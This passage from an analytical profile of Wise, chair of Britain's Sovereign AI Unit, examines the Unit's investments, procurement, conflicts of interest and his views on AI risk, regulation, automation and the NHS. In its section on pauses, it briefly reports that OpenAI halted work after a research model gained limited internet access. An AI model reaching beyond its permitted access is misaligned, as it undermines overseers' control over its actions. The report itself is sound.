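Opponents of state investment worry that officials will choose companies for political reasons, or put public money where private investors would have gone anyway. The economist Mariana Mazzucato, whose work Travers Smith connects with Labour's policy, argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* that governments have paid for much of the risky early work behind successful technologies and should get more of the reward. Wise responds to the worry about political favouritism by saying that the Unit backs national priorities only on commercial terms. He told the launch audience that every company "must have the potential to be a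 huge commercial success".

Private co-investors give taxpayers some protection by risking their own money at the same price. They also make it harder to show that the public money was necessary. Fractile could presumably have raised its £500 million without the Unit. A small company like Potential Sciences, which also gets time on the public supercomputers, is a better case for state support.

The complaint about size is harder to answer. The Unit's £500 million is about 1% of the Anthropic round that Wise uses to show what Britain lacks. Policy Connect's *The UK's £500m Sovereign AI Unit* also asked whether Britain's infrastructure would expand fast enough to keep pace with progress elsewhere. According to Tech.eu, Wise replied at the launch that the Unit's investments are large enough to change a young company's course. When founders need more, he said, the Unit will introduce them to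 the world's best investors and give them "a hotline to the British Business Bank".

This is a reasonable defence of small cheques, but it doesn't solve the problem he describes. By his own account, Britain loses its companies when they need very large sums, and by then the Unit can offer little more than introductions. Many of the world's best investors are American. If they provide most of the later money, they will also get most of the gains, and British savers will miss out again. The British Business Bank did join Fractile's very large round, but so did CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company.

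Wise has a better answer to venture investors who expected the Unit to be slow. It made nine investments in just over seven months, which is quick for any new fund. His story of the deal that took from Monday to Wednesday is less reassuring, because it left only Tuesday for due diligence, the checks on a company's finances, technology and legal position. Private investors sometimes hurry like this to win a popular deal, but the Unit is spending public money.

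### The state as a customer

Some critics think British AI companies need customers more than capital. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, argued that public services tend to buy AI from established technology companies, leaving British firms without "anchor customers", the large and dependable early buyers who bring in revenue and prove that a product works. Without such buyers, government support builds little lasting capacity, and British inventions help foreign businesses grow.

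The government has partly accepted this. In April it offered £80 million of contracts, worth up to £5 million each over one or two years, according to Boardwave. By September, when Wise promoted the scheme, the total was £100 million, the figure announced in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). The first challenges include raising productivity in the NHS and bringing AI into defence. Suppliers keep their intellectual property and can sell what they develop to others, according to Sovereign AI's *Procurement*. But the scheme is worth less than half a percent of the roughly £26 billion the British public sector spends on digital technology each year.

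In December the government made a larger commitment, agreeing to buy £146.8 million of hardware from Fractile, OLIX and another company, Lumai, before their products reach the market, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). That averages almost £49 million per company, about five times the largest cheque on the Unit's website, and the companies give up no shares. The hardware will go into the AI Research Resource. If the hardware works, the contracts could help these companies more than the Unit's investment did.

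They also make the state both a customer and a shareholder. It owns shares in Fractile and OLIX, so a large government order could raise the value of its own investment. Officials who choose between British chips will need to ignore this, or they may buy the wrong ones.

### Conflicts of interest

Wise still invests in AI for Balderton, according to London Tech Week, so his two jobs overlap. If the Unit invested in a company that Balderton partly owned, the investment could raise the value of Balderton's stake. The Unit and Balderton might also compete for the same deal, or Wise might learn the plans of a company that competes with one that Balderton has invested in.

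These are risks, not evidence that he has done anything wrong. The government didn't name Balderton as an investor in the Potential Sciences, Fractile and Agon deals, although it didn't name every investor.

The Unit's structure should also limit his influence over individual deals. It invests through British Technology Investments, a government-owned company. In a second answer in May 2026, Narayan said ministers would set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, while an investment committee would choose the companies, up to a set limit. Ashman, the managing partner since August, chairs that committee, which makes her position more sensitive than his. The Unit made its first investments before she arrived.

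Ashman has potential conflicts of her own, because her former firms, LocalGlobe and Latitude, also invest in British start-ups. When asked about her earlier venture capital roles and personal connections, Narayan said she had agreed with the department's most senior civil servant on detailed arrangements for standing aside. But Sovereign AI's notice on her appointment doesn't list her interests, so outsiders can't tell which decisions she should leave to others. A published list of Wise's interests would be at least as useful, because he still works for a firm that could gain from the Unit's decisions.

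## What does he say about AI risk, a pause and regulation?

Wise says much less about the dangers of AI than about the money Britain could make from it. His clearest statement on the subject is in the passage from early 2026 that Fleetwood quotes. There he rejects the idea that AI sovereignty means countries cooperating to "pause" AI development. He says that this and owning the whole stack are both technologically untenable, and economic and cultural dead ends.

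Wise doesn't name anyone who defines sovereignty as a pause, and most people who want a pause have a different reason. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, because it thought they could endanger society. Wise discusses whether a pause would make a country more sovereign, but not whether the systems are dangerous enough to justify one.

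"Technologically untenable" describes owning the whole stack better than it describes a pause, because Britain doesn't have the factories to make everything at home, while any lab can stop a training run. A pause is hard because rival governments would have to trust each other, and the supply chain Wise describes would make that a little easier. If one Dutch company makes the machines for printing the best chips, inspectors have few places to watch, though they would still have to deal with the millions of chips already in data centres.

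The economic cost of a pause depends on what stops. If it stopped the training of larger models, hospitals and companies could still find new uses for the existing ones. Wise doesn't explain what he means by a cultural dead end.

OpenAI has since paused some of its own work twice. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, that affected more of its work. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Governments stopping a whole industry for months would be a much larger step, but OpenAI, a leading developer, did stop and restart work without ruining itself.

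On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham means control over the machines, whereas in the sovereignty debate the term usually refers to control over suppliers. For example, Giacomelli (2026) argued in *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty* that Britain needs operational control of the AI behind its public services.

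Wise doesn't appear to have commented on Burnham's proposal or on OpenAI's halts. The proposal doesn't conflict with what Wise wrote, because it isn't a pause.

Sovereignty and international limits may also be more compatible than his passage implies, since a government could reasonably want both more AI of its own and common limits that apply to everyone. According to Stanford FSI, foreign governments responded to the June order by worrying mainly about an American "kill switch", and much less about what Anthropic's model could do. That could change if dangerous capabilities spread, because every country would then have an interest in preventing attacks on power grids and hospitals.

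### Early rules and small companies

Wise gave his fullest account of AI regulation at the Conservative Party conference in October 2023, a month before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. He told the podcast Jimmy's Jobs of the Future that the real risk was not "the Terminator turning up next week". He worried that governments would pass rules that shut out competition and helped only the biggest companies, and he wanted to speak up for "the AI little person". Balderton invests in small AI companies, so he also had a commercial interest in opposing such rules.

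He compared AI with the early internet. If governments had legislated in 1997, he said, everyone would still be using Internet Explorer and probably dial-up modems. The history doesn't support this well. Netscape's browser was still more popular than Internet Explorer in 1997. Microsoft overtook Netscape by including Internet Explorer with Windows, and the US government sued Microsoft in 1998 for abusing its monopoly. Congress had also already passed a law in 1996 that stopped people from suing most websites over what their users posted, and YouTube and Facebook later grew under that law.

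The worry is reasonable, because a rule that forces every developer to hire ten compliance staff would hardly affect Google but might put a company of 12 people out of business. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during the summit, replied that not every safety rule is "regulatory capture", the term for regulation that ends up serving the companies it should restrain. Some of the big companies' challengers were also asking governments to step in.

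Lawmakers can also write rules that mostly leave small companies alone. The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. One of Isambard-AI's chips performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so the Unit's full award of a million GPU hours comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ calculations, a seventh of the threshold. A start-up could use its whole award to train one model without facing those duties. Other parts of the Act, such as the rules for medical uses, apply to companies of any size.

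Britain never passed the law Wise worried about. Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Even without the law, a handful of very large companies lead the field, because training a leading model costs so much.

Wise's other comments on regulation are brief. He told Jimmy's Jobs that technology founders are naive to ignore the state, since regulation increasingly affects companies working on self-driving cars, healthcare and renewable energy. In September 2024 he wrote on Bluesky that cutting the cost of starting a business was the first step and "streamlining regulation to scale" the second. Two months later he promoted a guide by his firm, Balderton, to AI rules in Britain, the EU and the United States. Its follow-up, *The Founder’s Guide to AI Policy and Regulation*, describes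 a worldwide shift in emphasis from safety to innovation, driven by the Trump administration. This is the firm's account and doesn't show whether Wise welcomes the change.

He doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the EU AI Act, a British AI bill, the use of copyrighted work to train models or the AI Security Institute. Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a publicly funded research programme, lists him on its advisory board, along with people from Meta, Google Cloud and BAE Systems. The listing doesn't show what he advises.

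### Tractors and calculators

Wise told Anglofuturism that the people who build AI models are very bad at describing a good future because they are too "obsessed with the dystopian". When a host asked what would happen if machines took over all mental and manual work, Wise called this an extremist argument. He said the tractor once did the work of 50 men and a calculator already beats anyone at maths, and that countries that handled those changes well made gains never seen before.

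Farming is good evidence for him, because most farm jobs disappeared and most people still have work. Mark Kennedy, a professor of technology and business, says in Imperial College London's *Business as usual or the end of work?* that between 66% and 80% of people in Britain and America worked in agriculture in the 18th century, compared with 2% or 3% now. That range is probably too high for Britain, where economic historians put the share below half by the middle of that century, but the fall was still large.

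Tractors could only do farm work, so farm labourers could still find work in factories, and many of their grandchildren moved to offices. In Gresham College's *A World Without Work*, the economist Daniel Susskind starts from the idea that new technologies affect work in two ways. They replace people at some tasks but make them more productive at others, which can raise demand for them.

The Anglofuturism hosts were asking about software that can do all of a person's job, but Wise's examples involve software that does only part of it. If software learns to do nine-tenths of an accountant's work, she can spend all her time on the last tenth and serve ten times as many clients, so she keeps her job if enough new clients turn up. New clients won't help her once the software can do the last tenth too.

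Tractors also replaced horses, which had no other work to move to. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. People can do far more than horses, so they may never be replaced in the same way. But that depends on how much of people's work AI can learn to do, which we can't predict from the history of farm machinery.

The idea isn't fringe either. OpenAI's charter defines the technology the company is trying to build as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wise may be right that OpenAI will fail, or that full automation is too far off to plan for, but he would need to say why.

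He thinks societies need help to adapt. In the 2023 podcast, he said that people had needed new policies to get through the Industrial Revolution, and that the welfare state was part of a bargain between business and government after the Second World War. He thought another such bargain was approaching. This view is more careful than the tractor comparison, and history supports it: in the early 19th century, British wages grew far more slowly than output for decades.

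### When large firms need fewer people

In *Start-Up Century*, Wise expects many of the people who leave large firms to work for themselves. He told Jimmy's Jobs that firms are now going through what farms went through over the last hundred years and factories over the last two or three decades. In 2026 he told Anglofuturism that automation "thins the big employers" and that entrepreneurship is the way out. So he expects AI to put some people out of work, and his loan for founders is partly a response to that.

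According to Literary Titan's mostly admiring review, *Start-Up Century* argues that AI, online shopping and social media give individuals tools that only large companies used to have. One of its examples is a lawyer who left her job and built a website for writing wills, which took no coding and cost her a little under £1,000.

Her business also shows the weakness of the argument. The same tools that let her build the site for £1,000 would let a hundred other lawyers copy it, and many of her customers could now ask a chatbot to draft the will instead.

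Publishers Weekly's review of *Start-Up Century* is much harsher, calling the book "enthusiastic if unrealistic". The reviewer credits Wise with admitting that most entrepreneurs' finances are insecure, but doubts that government support could make self-employment a real substitute for steady jobs. The reviewer also asks who would work for all these entrepreneurs. Most self-employed people in Britain have no employees, and AI may let more of them manage without any, which weakens that objection.

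A bigger problem for the book's forecast is that self-employment in Britain hasn't grown steadily since Wise began writing. About five million people were self-employed just before the pandemic. The number then fell sharply, and in 2025 it was still well below that peak. Tax changes explain some of the fall, and AI may yet reverse it.

Wise is most convincing on pensions. British employers have to enrol most of their staff in a workplace pension, but nobody enrols the self-employed. In 2023 he asked who the government would negotiate with if a fifth of workers ended up outside large firms. It can strike a deal with the head of a car company, but a million freelancers have no single leader to negotiate with.

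### AI in the NHS

Wise thinks Britons will feel the benefits of AI most directly in healthcare. He told Anglofuturism that most of medicine has been "getting better at guessing". He said doctors now have the best predictive model of human health ever built, which can match a drug to a particular patient's cancer. He also said serious political parties, polling in double digits, want to keep AI out of the NHS. He likens this to throwing out calculators and blood tests. The hosts' summary doesn't name the parties or the model.

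A calculator gives everyone the same right answer, but a predictive model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a program that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Blood tests are a better comparison than calculators, because laboratories have to check their accuracy before doctors rely on them. A ban on AI in the NHS would remove useful tools, such as the software that already helps doctors read stroke patients' brain scans, but the NHS could keep them under a rule that each tool must first be shown to work on British patients.

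He also sees the NHS as a place to build companies, and hopes it will produce an "AstraZeneca 2.0" or a modern Florence Nightingale, who used statistical charts to argue for better care of soldiers after the Crimean War. He called the NHS the largest workforce on Earth with a single goal, but Walmart employs about 2.1 million people and the English NHS roughly 1.5 million. NHS records are probably more attractive to an AI company than the size of the workforce, since they cover almost the whole population from birth to death.

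Wise could also gain financially from the NHS's use of AI, though that doesn't weaken the case for it. Health technology is one of his specialities at Balderton, and his RAi UK profile lists Sophia Genetics among the companies where he is a board member or observer. Its software helps hospitals analyse genetic data, including data from cancer patients.

### Worry inside government

Anglofuturism's hosts began by asking whether anyone in government was "freaking out" enough about AI. Wise replied that most people there were freaking out less than he was. He said British calm is reassuring in a crisis and maddening in a transformation, and that understanding of AI needs to spread faster across Whitehall. He seems to fear that the state will adopt AI too slowly, which is compatible with worrying little about dangerous systems.

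### The Unit's own work on safety

The Sovereign AI Unit has committed to more on safety than its chair has in public. It named "AI governance and safety" as one of the five areas where it would invest, arguing that British companies could lead the world in it. This treats safety as a market, in which a company might sell, for example, tests that show whether a bank's AI system is reliable or tools that detect when an AI agent exceeds its instructions.

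The investments have mostly gone elsewhere so far. Of the companies whose deals the government has described in detail, Agon comes closest, because its simulated battlefields can test defence AI as well as train it. Doubleword, one of the companies that received computing time, lets government and regulated customers audit models inside their own secure systems, according to The Executive Magazine's *Britain bets £500M on its own AI future*.

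ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding* reported that, at its launch in April, the Unit planned to draw staff from the AI Security Institute. People who have tested advanced models for dangers should be good at spotting weak technical claims from any company, including those that don't work on safety.

The Unit also offers to help companies "navigate and shape regulatory innovation", in ITPro's words. Helping small companies understand the rules addresses Wise's old complaint that regulation favours big ones. Helping them shape the rules is more delicate, because the government now owns part of some companies it may have to regulate, and strict rules could lower the value of its shares. Stricter rules would instead raise the value of a stake in a testing company, because the company would get more customers.
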